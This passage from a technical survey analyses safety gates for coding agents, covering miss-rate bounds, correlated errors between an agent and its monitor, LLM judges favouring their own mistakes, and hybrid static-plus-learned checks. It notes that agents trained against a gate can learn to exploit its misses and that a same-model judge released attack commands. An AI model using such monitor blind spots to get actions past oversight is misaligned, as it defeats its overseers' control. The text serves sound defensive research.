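A gate that misses nothing in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If a check misses none of n independent harmful cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 cases with no misses, the upper bound is about 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 cases without a miss. If there is one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs about 4,700 cases.

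ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 prohibited commands, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/4,174, or about 0.07%, if the cases are independent. But 2,685 of the commands were automatically generated variations. A gate that blocks one command will usually block the same command with a different file name, so testing the second adds little information. If 4,000 commands were made from 100 originals, and every variation got the same result as its original, the upper bound would be 3% instead of 0.075%. Counting only ShellPlan's other 1,489 commands gives an upper bound of 0.2%, and even that may be too low because the collections may overlap.

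The same problem affects a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. None of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions succeeded against any of three Claude models in automatic mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.4% for each model. But the test consisted of 72 scenarios, each run 10 times. If runs of the same scenario tend to have the same result, the bound is closer to 3/72, or about 4%.

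This result also provides little evidence about the gate itself, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks unaided. Without automatic mode, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded on average. In a weblog post about the result, Willison (2026) asked for "more independent confirmation".

The bound applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. Trajectory Labs' attacks were optimized against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who optimized attacks against the current models and the gate would produce different cases, and the bound from the earlier result of zero successes would not apply to them.

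### A measured rate and a proof

A measured miss rate is an average over a distribution of cases, so it can change when users make different requests or attackers try new methods. A proof of soundness covers rare and hostile cases too, but only where its assumptions hold.

A sound gate can therefore miss a harmful action only if the assumptions fail for that action, which gives a bound on its miss rate:

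miss rate ≤ share of harmful actions for which the assumptions fail.

If symbolic links break the assumptions of a proof in 2% of harmful actions and nothing else does, the gate misses at most 2% of them. Evaluators have to estimate that 2% from real cases because they can't prove it from the program's text, and their estimate has the same sampling and labeling problems as any measured miss rate.

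One assumption behind ShellPlan's proof, for instance, rests on 765 recorded runs in which `git` started no unexpected program. By the rule of three, `git` could still start one in up to about 0.4% of runs, or more if many of the recorded runs were similar. This bound is weaker than the 0.07% that the 4,174 prohibited commands appeared to give. Even if the proof is correct, confidence in the gate also depends on such tests of its assumptions.

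An assumption is often easier to check than a classifier's judgement. A gate can check the version of `git` before each run and escalate the command if that version is untested. There is no comparable list of conditions to check for a classifier's misses. But how often the assumptions fail also changes under attack. If an attacker can create a symbolic link, and links break the proof, the 2% failure rate measured in ordinary work could become 100% for the attacker's attempts.

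## When the predictor and the agent make the same mistakes

Before a coding agent proposes a command, it usually has some idea of what the command will do, and it drops many commands that would cause damage. If the agent isn't trying to cause harm, the harmful actions that reach the gate are mostly the ones whose danger it didn't foresee. A gate that is good at catching harmful actions in general may miss many of these, especially if it predicts effects the same way the agent does.

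### The miss rate that matters

Suppose that, over many sessions, an agent considers 1,000 harmful actions. It foresees the harm in 900 of them and rejects those, but it doesn't foresee the harm in the other 100 and proposes them. The gate has a miss rate of 10% on the full 1,000, so it would allow 100 of them. The damage depends on how many of the 100 actions the gate would allow are ones the agent proposes.

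| Gate | Misses among the 900 rejected actions | Misses among the 100 proposed actions | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the agent's | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Shares 60 of the agent's blind spots | 40 | 60 | 10% |
| Same predictor as the agent | 0 | 100 | 10% |

All three gates would get the same score on a benchmark of the 1,000 actions. In use, the last gate adds no protection and allows ten times as many harmful actions as the first.

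The number that matters is the conditional miss rate, the share of harmful actions that the gate allows among those the agent actually proposes. If A is the event that the agent proposes a given harmful action and M is the event that the gate would miss it, then

P(M | A) = P(A and M) / P(A).

For the gate that shares 60 blind spots with the agent, this is 0.06 / 0.10, or 60%. A gate with a worse overall score can therefore be safer. For example, a gate that missed 20% of harmful actions, independently of the agent, would allow 20 of the 100 proposals, while this gate allows 60.

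The last row of the table is an extreme case, because a language model doesn't always give the same answer twice. When Yang and colleagues repeated their runs, Claude Code's classifier changed some of its verdicts on the same actions. Querying the agent's own model a second time can therefore catch some of the agent's mistakes.

Some published miss rates, such as Anthropic's 17% for overeager actions, are already conditional on the agent having really proposed the action. Shared errors could help explain why the classifier missed a smaller share of the synthetic examples of data leaks, but those were also clearer cases, so the gap doesn't show how much the two models' errors overlap.

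### Why separately built programs fail together

Engineers ran into the same problem with N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority result. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only one input in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. For each input *x*, let θ(x) be the share of programs that would fail on it, out of all the programs that programmers might write for the task. θ(x) is a measure of how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs at random, written by people who have never met. Both fail on *x* with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

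P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the square of the mean failure rate, which would be the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult and otherwise makes joint failures more common.

The effect can be large. Suppose 90% of harmful commands are easy to recognize and 2% of predictors miss them, while the other 10% are hard and 82% of predictors miss them. The average miss rate is 10%, but the chance that two randomly chosen predictors both miss a command is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or about 6.8%. If one predictor is the agent's and the other is the gate's, about 68 of the 1,000 harmful actions get through, instead of the 10 expected if their mistakes were independent. This can happen even if the predictors share no code or training data.

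Eckhardt and Lee's own example uses much more reliable programs. The average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. Even so, the formula gives a joint failure rate about 145 times the rate expected if the programs failed independently. Engineers would need 17 programs to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, rather than the 5 they would need if failures were independent.

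The result describes the average over random pairs, and two particular programs may still fail on entirely different inputs. It also assumes that both come from the same population. If the agent and the gate come from different populations, with difficulties θ_A and θ_G, the same calculation gives

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_G] + Cov(θ_A, θ_G).

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both the agent and the gate. It can be negative if the gate tends to do well on cases that are hard for the agent, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The designer of a gate should therefore look for a method that is good at the agent's hard cases, even if it is worse at the easy ones.

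### The Knight–Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. In it, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 random tests, each version ran on the same million random inputs.

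Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed on about 127 inputs. Instead, two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on each of two of those inputs.

One of the shared mistakes was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but some programmers checked for only one of these angles. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher doesn't explain the overlap.

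Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment was a small class project with too little testing and no proper development method. They said that in their own study of six programs, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the six-program study never tested for independence. Counting identical faults doesn't test for it, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, some of the faults that caused joint failures were in unrelated parts of the code. They also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a method close to the critics' own and also rejected independence.

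Extra programs still helped in the experiment. A majority vote among three of the 27 programs failed on an average of 0.004% of inputs, far less often than a single program. Knight and Leveson concluded that the benefit may be much smaller than one would calculate by assuming that the programs fail independently.

### Shared errors in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for similar overlap in several hundred language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so that baseline is probably too low, but the result still shows that different models often make the same mistakes.

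This figure leaves out how often the two models are wrong together, so it is not a conditional miss rate. When the gate compares a forecast with a policy, it also matters whether the models make the same mistake. Suppose the policy forbids deleting `src/` or `docs/`. The agent expects `make clean` to delete only `build/`, but it will delete `src/`. The gate will still block the command if the predictor wrongly expects it to delete `docs/`, but will allow it if the predictor, like the agent, expects it to delete only `build/`.

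Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, but in the set of 71 models, sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with pairs of more accurate models agreeing more often on their wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge that marks answers against its own accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially related ones.

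Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. The largest Qwen2.5 model tested rated a much smaller Qwen2.5 model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers.

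The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. *Verification Mirage* (2026) comes closer to testing a gate, because it measures whether models accept their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. Every model tested did, even after the study adjusted for how lenient the model was as a judge and how readily each model's errors were accepted in general. The questions were about medical images, so the size of the effect may differ for shell commands.

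### The same experiment with coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. The study combined five agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on the million inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

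Most of the failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program has to find the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Several agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had both failed at least once. Of the pairs written by the same agent system, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) of the pairs written by different systems. Using a different agent therefore helped only a little on average, but the choice of agent mattered a great deal, since none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the initial tests failed on any of the million inputs. Majority voting among three programs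 still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131.

This was a single task, with one program per combination. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. It measured how much a majority vote improved reliability, as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent.

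| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |
| All from the same prompting method | 41% | 42% |
| From at least two prompting methods | 44% | 44% |

Changing the model helped, but it achieved less than half of the possible gain. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that telling the agent's own model to act as a strict reviewer will do little to stop it from making the same mistakes as the agent.

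Nogueira and colleagues also report that failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This would make a gate less reliable, because many destructive commands are edge cases. Their overlap score rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on edge cases, but much of the rise may come from the number of tests. The highest possible score grows with that number, from 3 for ten tests to about 4.4 for 20.6, the average number of edge cases per problem. The advantage of using a different model grew by more than the test count would explain, which suggests that a second model is more useful on edge cases than on ordinary tests.

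In this study, stronger models' failures were more distinct from those of other models, the opposite of the trend in the multiple-choice studies. But the studies tested different models and used different measures. This one counted failures on the same tests, while the multiple-choice studies compared wrong answers. It is therefore unclear whether the mistakes of an agent and its gate will become more or less alike as models improve.

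### How a gate comes to share an agent's errors

The most obvious cause of shared mistakes is using one model as both agent and predictor. Zhao and colleagues did this by default in their tests of predictive gates. If the model wrongly predicts that a deletion command will leave linked folders alone, it may propose the command as the agent and then approve it as the gate.

Two different models can learn the same error from their training data. Developers train models on much of the same public code and documentation, so a mistake in a popular tutorial can end up in several of them. Developers may also train a small predictor on a larger model's forecasts, as Chen and colleagues did for SafePred, and the small model can then learn the larger one's mistakes. Records of ordinary agent sessions contain few disasters, so they give a predictor few examples of the commands that the agent misjudges.

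Even models with nothing else in common can make the same mistake when they lack the same information. If neither the agent nor the gate has read the Makefile, both will probably expect `make clean` to delete compiled files, even if it does something else. In the reported loss of 48,000 files, a predictor given only the agent's script would have had no sign of the junctions. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, θ is close to 1 for these cases, and a better model cannot lower it without more information.

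Training an agent against the gate also raises the share of its harmful proposals that the gate misses. Suppose an agent proposes 100 harmful actions and the gate blocks 90. The developer penalizes the agent for every blocked action, and the agent learns to avoid 80 of the 90. It now proposes 20 harmful actions, and the gate still allows 10. The conditional miss rate has risen from 10% to 50%, although no more harmful actions get through.

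The outcome is worse if the agent also learns that the actions the gate misses are a good way to finish tasks. If it proposes 30 of those actions instead of 10, three times as much harm gets through. Evaluators therefore need to report the number of harmful proposals along with the conditional miss rate. It is uncertain how often training has this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies models trained with tests that wrongly pass some incorrect programs, and in one model family the trend was away from exploitation.

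An attacker who can tamper with what both models read or learn from can also create shared mistakes on purpose.

### A different model, more information or different data

The simplest remedy is to use another developer's model for the gate. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested this with 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6, including code and tutorials, to which Song added 150 errors. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%.

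The improvement may come more from the second reviewer's quality than from its being a different model, because two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better than Claude reviewing in a fresh session. The sample was small, and Song could not verify some of the records. The errors were planted, so the experiment doesn't show how often Claude misses its own mistakes, which a gate's designer needs to know.

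Zhao and colleagues tested predictors from other developers in a setup closer to a real gate, and the agent's own model protected the agent better than they did. A different model is still worth trying, but its errors may not be independent of the agent's, even if it comes from another developer. If the model is weak, its own mistakes can also outweigh the benefit of using a different one.

There is better evidence for giving the checker extra information. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains why a checker can improve on an agent's work even when both use the same model. The checker can focus on one claim at a time, compare several attempts that disagree, and look up or recompute a fact. The agent had the same tools, but may have had no reason to use them on that point. A gate could, for example, open the Makefile or list every link in a directory before a recursive deletion. Missing information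 also explained most of the classifier's misses in Yang and colleagues' test of Claude Code, and replacing its model would have done little to prevent them.

Information helps only if the gate's designer knows what to collect or the model requests it. A model that has never learned that junctions are dangerous may not check for them, whether it is the agent or the gate. Ordinary code can list the links before every deletion, whether or not the model would have checked for them.

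Different training data is the least tested of these remedies. The obvious approach is to train the gate on recorded effects of real commands, including many harmful ones, rather than on another model's descriptions of them. None of the studies described here trains two gates from the same starting model on different data and compares their conditional miss rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

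Giving the agent and the gate the same corrections could also make them more likely to share their remaining mistakes. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Something similar could happen if a developer used one collection of past accidents to improve both models. Each would make fewer mistakes, but those left would mainly be ones the collection didn't cover, and both models would be likely to make them. Keeping some of the accidents for the gate alone would avoid part of this problem, but the agent would be less careful than if it had learned from all of them.

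### Whether static analysis is independent

Static analysers and language models make mistakes for different reasons. An analyser can join two pieces of a path exactly, while the language model CWM did worst on nested string operations. But an analyser can do little with a call to `eval`, whereas a language model may correctly guess what the call will run from the surrounding code. Because the hard cases differ, the covariance between the two methods' errors could be close to zero or even negative. No study described here has measured it for a coding agent and a static gate.

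Faults with different causes can still produce failures on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson found. File system links are a likely example. An agent may forget them when it writes a deletion script, and an analyser's designer may leave them out to keep the model simple. If both omit them, the analyser's proof that the script is safe will be wrong in exactly the cases where the agent has made a mistake.

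This weakens a sound analyser's guarantee in a way that the overall miss rate doesn't show. Suppose links break the proof's assumptions in 20 of the 1,000 harmful actions the agent considers, and nothing else breaks them. The overall miss rate is then at most 2%. But if the agent never foresees the danger of links, all 20 will be among the 100 it proposes, and the limit on the conditional miss rate rises to 20%.

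Specifications written by a language model can reintroduce the agent's errors. The command `git clean -fdx` deletes files that Git isn't tracking, including those the project tells it to ignore. Ignored files are often compiled output, but they may also include `.env` and the passwords in it. An agent that treats ignored files as compiled output may propose the command to tidy up. If the same model wrote in the specification that the command deletes only compiled output, the analyser will derive a bound that omits `.env`, and the gate will allow the command, even though the rest of the proof may be correct.

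The analyser would also hide the model's uncertainty, because it treats the answers in a specification as fact. A direct question about the command might have produced an uncertain answer from the model, and the gate could have escalated the command. The same risk arises if a coding agent writes the analyser's rules, since the circle mistake shows that several agents can get the same logic wrong in several languages.

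Running the real program, as Caruca does to derive its specifications, can keep the predictor from sharing the agent's mistakes, because the recorded result would contradict a false belief about what an option does. However, a language model supplies Caruca's list of options, and if the model omits an option or misdescribes its values, Caruca would not test that option properly. Designers can reduce this risk by having a person check the list against the manual, or by making the gate escalate any option without a specification.

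### Measuring the overlap

To measure the conditional miss rate, evaluators can let an agent work in disposable copies of real projects while the gate records its verdicts without blocking anything. They then label each action as harmful or harmless by checking its observed effects against the policy. The rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate would have allowed. Evaluators need a second set of runs with blocking switched on to include what the agent tries after a refusal.

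The labels should not come from a related language model. If the agent, the gate and the labeller all miss the same danger, the action will count as harmless and the miss rate will not include it. The more dangers all three miss, the lower the measured miss rate will be.

A high conditional miss rate may mean that the gate shares the agent's errors or that it is too lenient. Comparing several agents and gates can separate these explanations. The statistical model in *Verification Mirage* estimates how readily each checker accepts wrong answers and how readily each model's errors pass, then tests whether checkers are more lenient with their own errors than these estimates predict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) scores checkers separately on their own work, on work from related models and on work from models in other families.

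Evaluators can also give both models the same T harmful actions and ask whether each is safe. Suppose the agent's model misses F_A of them and the gate misses F_G. If their errors were independent, the expected number of shared misses would be F_A × F_G / T. In the example with 1,000 actions, that is 100 × 100 / 1,000, or 10, so 60 shared misses would be six times the expected number.

Goel and colleagues describe a related measure called error consistency, which compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance:

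k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed share of cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. For the gate that shares 60 blind spots with the agent, both models are wrong on 60 actions and both are right on 860, so c_obs is 0.92. With c_exp at 0.82, k ≈ 0.56. k is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones.

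These measures are convenient for choosing between possible gates, but they rely on the agent's answers to direct questions, which don't always match what it does during a task. The final test therefore has to use actions the agent proposed while working on tasks.

Harmful proposals are scarce, which limits how precisely evaluators can measure the gate's miss rate on them. With 60 misses among 100 harmful proposals, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The problem is much worse for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. If an agent proposed one in a thousand of the harmful actions it considered, and the gate independently missed one in a thousand, only one in a million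 would get through. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about three million harmful cases with no joint misses to support that figure.

Multiplying the two systems' miss rates together assumes that their errors are independent, which is very hard to test. A miss rate measured on the agent's own harmful proposals is less precise than the product appears to be, but it already includes the errors the two systems share. It applies only to the pair tested, and evaluators have to measure it again whenever the developer updates either model.

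## Combining learned predictions with provable checks

A gate that uses both a sound static check and a learned predictor needs a rule for cases where they disagree, and that rule determines whether the gate stays sound.

### When the two checks disagree

The static check allows only harmless actions, as long as its proof's assumptions hold. If the gate requires both the static check and the predictor to allow an action, then under the same assumptions it allows only harmless actions too, however bad the predictor is. If permission from either check is enough, the gate allows every harmful action that the predictor misses.

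The guarantee still holds if a learned predictor blocks an action that the static check has proved safe, but not if it allows one that the check has failed to prove safe.

| Static check | Predictor | Both must allow | Either may allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows | Allows | Allow | Allow |
| Allows | Blocks | Block | Allow |
| Blocks | Allows | Block | Allow |
| Blocks | Blocks | Block | Block |

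The rule is hardest to follow when the static check blocks a command and the predictor allows it. A proof often fails only because the analysis was too imprecise, so the predictor will often be right to allow the command.

Suppose evaluators run both checks on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions. The static check misses 2 harmful actions, because its assumptions don't hold for them, and blocks 300 harmless ones. The predictor misses 10 harmful actions and blocks 20 harmless ones.

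| Gate | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Static check alone | 2 | 300 |
| Predictor alone | 10 | 20 |
| Both must allow | 0–2 | 300–320 |
| Either may allow | 10–12 | 0–20 |

The exact numbers depend on how much the two checks' errors overlap. If both checks must allow an action, the 2 harmful actions the static check misses are stopped only if the predictor catches them. If either check may allow an action, the 10 harmful actions the predictor misses would still run even if the static check missed none, so the proofs would reduce false blocks without preventing any harm.

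### What happens when a language model can release commands

Designers have a strong reason to let a predictor release some of the 300 falsely blocked actions. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a gate that does this. The gate first undoes simple disguises in a shell command, such as encoded text. It then gives the command a risk score from 0 to 1, based on the program, the paths, the command's structure and a list of 139 known attack patterns.

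CARE allows commands that score below 0.15 and blocks those that score 0.35 or more. Between these thresholds, it immediately blocks a command if there is strong evidence against it, such as a write to a protected path, and sends the rest to a language model judge. Liu and colleagues also tested a version without the judge, which blocks everything between the thresholds. Comparing the two versions shows the effect of letting the judge allow some of these commands. Neither version is sound, because the score is a heuristic and not a proof.

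| Test | Static rules alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands missed, of 220 | 53 | 53 |
| Safe commands blocked, of 329 | 6 | 3 |
| Attack commands allowed that ran successfully, of 600 | 224 | 315 |

On the main test, the judge halves the false blocks. If 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, false blocks would fall from about 180 to 90, and CARE would miss about 24 dangerous commands with or without the judge. However, the improvement comes from only three commands, all of which used `rsync` to copy files between machines, and it is not statistically significant.

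The result for attack commands is much worse. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote these 600 commands in response to harmful requests and also served as the judge. The judge released 92 commands that the static rules had blocked, and 91 of them ran successfully. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge was too lenient because the same model had written the commands, which would be a case of correlated errors. They did not test a judge from another developer, so the size of this effect is unknown. They recommend the version without the judge for users who care most about preventing harm.

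The judge also cannot catch any of the 53 dangerous commands that the static rules miss, because CARE never sends it a command that scores below 0.15. Lowering that threshold to 0.10 would catch 46 of the 53 but would also block 70 more safe commands. A designer could send these 116 commands to the judge instead of blocking them all. The judge could then only block commands that the static rules would allow, so it could reduce the number of misses but not increase it, and it would block at most 70 more safe commands.

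### The order of the checks

A trial run can recover many false blocks without relying on a prediction for permission. A gate could apply its checks in this order:

1. Prove what it can. The static analyser computes a bound on the action's effects. If the bound lies within the policy and the predictor finds no danger, the action runs.
2. Try what it can undo. If there is no proof, or the predictor has found a danger, and the system can hold back all the effects, the gate runs the action in an isolated copy. It keeps the result if the policy permits every change and otherwise discards it.
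3. Escalate the rest. A person receives the reason the proof failed, any evidence from a trial and the predictor's forecast.

The second step can guarantee that only permitted changes become permanent, provided that the isolation holds back and records every effect and ordinary code compares the record with the policy. The policy must also forbid changes that could do damage later, such as an edit to a Git hook. If a language model makes the comparison, as in Caper, this step can miss violations, as any learned check can.

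The predictor can block an action at any point, which may save the time of a trial, and its forecast can show the person what is likely to happen. A reassuring forecast could mislead that person, so the message should begin with what the gate could not prove. People approve nearly every prompt they receive, so the first two steps also help by keeping the number of prompts low.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, calls the general design "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". It recommends the design when designers know which outcomes are allowed, even if they don't know which is best. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies the design to agents that modify orders and issue refunds. Its policies are programs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and a tool call runs only if the policy allows it. If the policy denies a call, the agent can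 correct it or Lean can repair it with a proof, but the agent cannot override the denial.

A learned model can also help decide when to involve a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a model to sort each proposed action into execute, ask or refuse, using the task, the earlier steps and stored information about the user. A gate with a static check could act on "ask" or "refuse" whatever the check found, but it could act on "execute" only if the check had proved the action safe.

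### `make clean` and a published package

Suppose the agent proposes `make clean`, the policy permits changes only inside `build/`, and the static checker has no specification for `make`. The checker can't prove that the command follows the policy in either of the workspaces described earlier. In the harmless workspace, the predictor reads the Makefile and correctly predicts that the command will delete only `build/`, but the gate can't approve a command based on a prediction alone. It therefore runs `make clean` in a copy of the workspace with the network off, finds that every deleted file was in `build/`, and keeps the result without interrupting the user.

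In the other workspace, the predictor forecasts the loss of `src/` and `.git/`, so the gate can block the command without a trial. If the deletion were hidden in a compiled program that the predictor couldn't read, a trial would still reveal it. If the Makefile also tried to clear a shared cache on a remote server, a trial couldn't settle the question, so the gate would escalate.

The agent might propose to publish the project as a package in a public registry. An analyser might prove that the command contacts only the registry, but nobody can recall the package once strangers have downloaded it. The gate therefore can't try out the upload, but it can first build the package in a copy of the project and list its contents. If the list includes `.env`, the gate blocks the command.

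If the list contains nothing forbidden, the gate escalates to a person, who receives the list, the destination and the forecast. The forecast might be that the new version removes a function other projects use. It may be wrong, but it gives the person something specific to check. If the person approves, the gate should upload the same package it inspected, because a second build could differ.

### Blocking actions that have no way back

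A gate's choice between trying an action and escalating it depends on whether it can undo the action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is a gate that checks this for agents that use customer-service tools. For each tool that changes something, a person records whether another tool can reverse the change and how much would be lost. POLAR then searches for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action.

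Each call gets a score from 0 to 1. A call with an exact inverse scores highest, though its score also depends on the author's confidence in that entry. A call that the agent can only partly undo, such as a booking with a cancellation fee, scores lower. Calls that make irreversible changes or have effects outside the system score 0. POLAR blocks the action if any call in the sequence scores below 0.80.

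Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average task reward rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Qwen3-8B's reward on airline tasks rose from 0.351 to 0.462, while the stronger Qwen3.5-27B's reward on retail tasks fell from 0.383 to 0.173. One possible reason is that stronger agents make fewer mistakes for the gate to prevent, so its blocks mostly hinder them. Reward measures how well the agent completes tasks, so these results don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

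Whether an action can be reversed also doesn't determine whether it is permitted. A user may want the agent to publish a package even though nobody can undo it, and an easily reversed change may still break the policy. For a coding agent, a score like POLAR's is therefore more useful for choosing the next check than for making the final decision. The score also depends on the handwritten entries being correct, and Kang and colleagues describe the undo sequence as a hypothesis, not a proof that recovery will succeed.

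### What a statistical guarantee covers

ProbGuard (originally Pro2Guard) learns a model of an agent's behaviour, then calculates exactly how likely that model is to reach an unsafe state. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested it on simulated household robots and self-driving cars.

An expert chooses yes-or-no questions about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard estimates these probabilities by counting transitions in recorded runs. In one example, the robot turned on the stove in 31 of 184 transitions (16.85%) from a state in which the stove was off.

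A program called a model checker then computes the probability that the robot will never reach an unsafe state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the robot or adds a warning to its prompt.

The guarantee concerns the error in this probability. Let p be the probability of staying safe in the true Markov chain and p̂ the estimate from the learned one. With enough recorded runs,

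Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the estimate from the recorded runs is within 10 percentage points of the true probability. If the estimate is 95%, the true probability could still be 85%, so this guarantee is much weaker than soundness.

The guarantee also assumes that the expert's questions capture everything relevant. Suppose a similar model for a coding agent records whether the agent is deleting a directory but not whether the directory contains links. It would learn the average danger of deleting directories with and without links. More data would make that average more precise, but the model still couldn't identify a directory that was far more dangerous than the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't cover such errors.

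The ProbGuard experiments don't meet the conditions for the guarantee either, so their results are ordinary test results. The experiments used 30 recorded runs per task or driving scenario, but the paper's analysis requires between 530 and about 100,000 for the household tasks. Without ProbGuard, the household agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. With the strictest threshold and a forced stop, unsafe behavior fell to 2.60% and task completion to 10.42%. With a warning instead of a stop, the rates were 14.07% and 47.74%.

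### Letting a model search for the proof

When a proof fails, a language model can still help by proposing a different one. In this approach, which researchers call generate-and-check, the model proposes a formal object, such as a description of a loop, and an independent program checks it. A wrong proposal fails the check, so it wastes time but cannot make the gate unsound.

For the script that counts up to 100 deletions, a model might propose that `count` always stays in [0, 100]. The analyser can confirm this range without finding one by widening. If the model proposed [0, 50], the check would fail, because a pass through the loop that starts with `count` at 50 ends with it at 51. A good proposal can therefore let the analyser prove that a script is permitted when it would otherwise have wrongly blocked it. A forecast of the script's effects cannot provide that proof.

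Gu and colleagues use the same method to build parts of the analyser itself. A language model writes the abstract steps that an analyser uses to verify neural networks. Ordinary code checks each proposal for errors in its form, and a second model tries to repair any it finds. A solver then either proves that the step is sound for every possible input or produces a counterexample. The system also measures how far each unsound proposal is from being sound, and gives the model the closest one so far, with its counterexample, as the starting point for its next attempt.

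One test used HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 for inputs below −3, 1 for inputs above 3, and a straight line in between. If a model proposed using the straight line everywhere, inputs between 4 and 6 would give outputs between 7/6 and 3/2. The true output for those inputs is always 1, so a solver could return this case as a counterexample. The system found a sound rule for HardSigmoid in a widely used domain. According to Gu and colleagues, the literature had no such rule for that domain.

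The method works because HardSigmoid has an exact mathematical definition that the solver can use. Programs such as `git` and `make` have manuals and source code, but no comparably simple definition. If a language model writes a specification for one, a solver can check whether the specification contradicts itself, but not whether it describes the program on the user's machine. Similarly, if a model writes a policy for the user, a solver can check it for contradictions, but not whether it matches what the user wants.

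### Evidence that a solver cannot check

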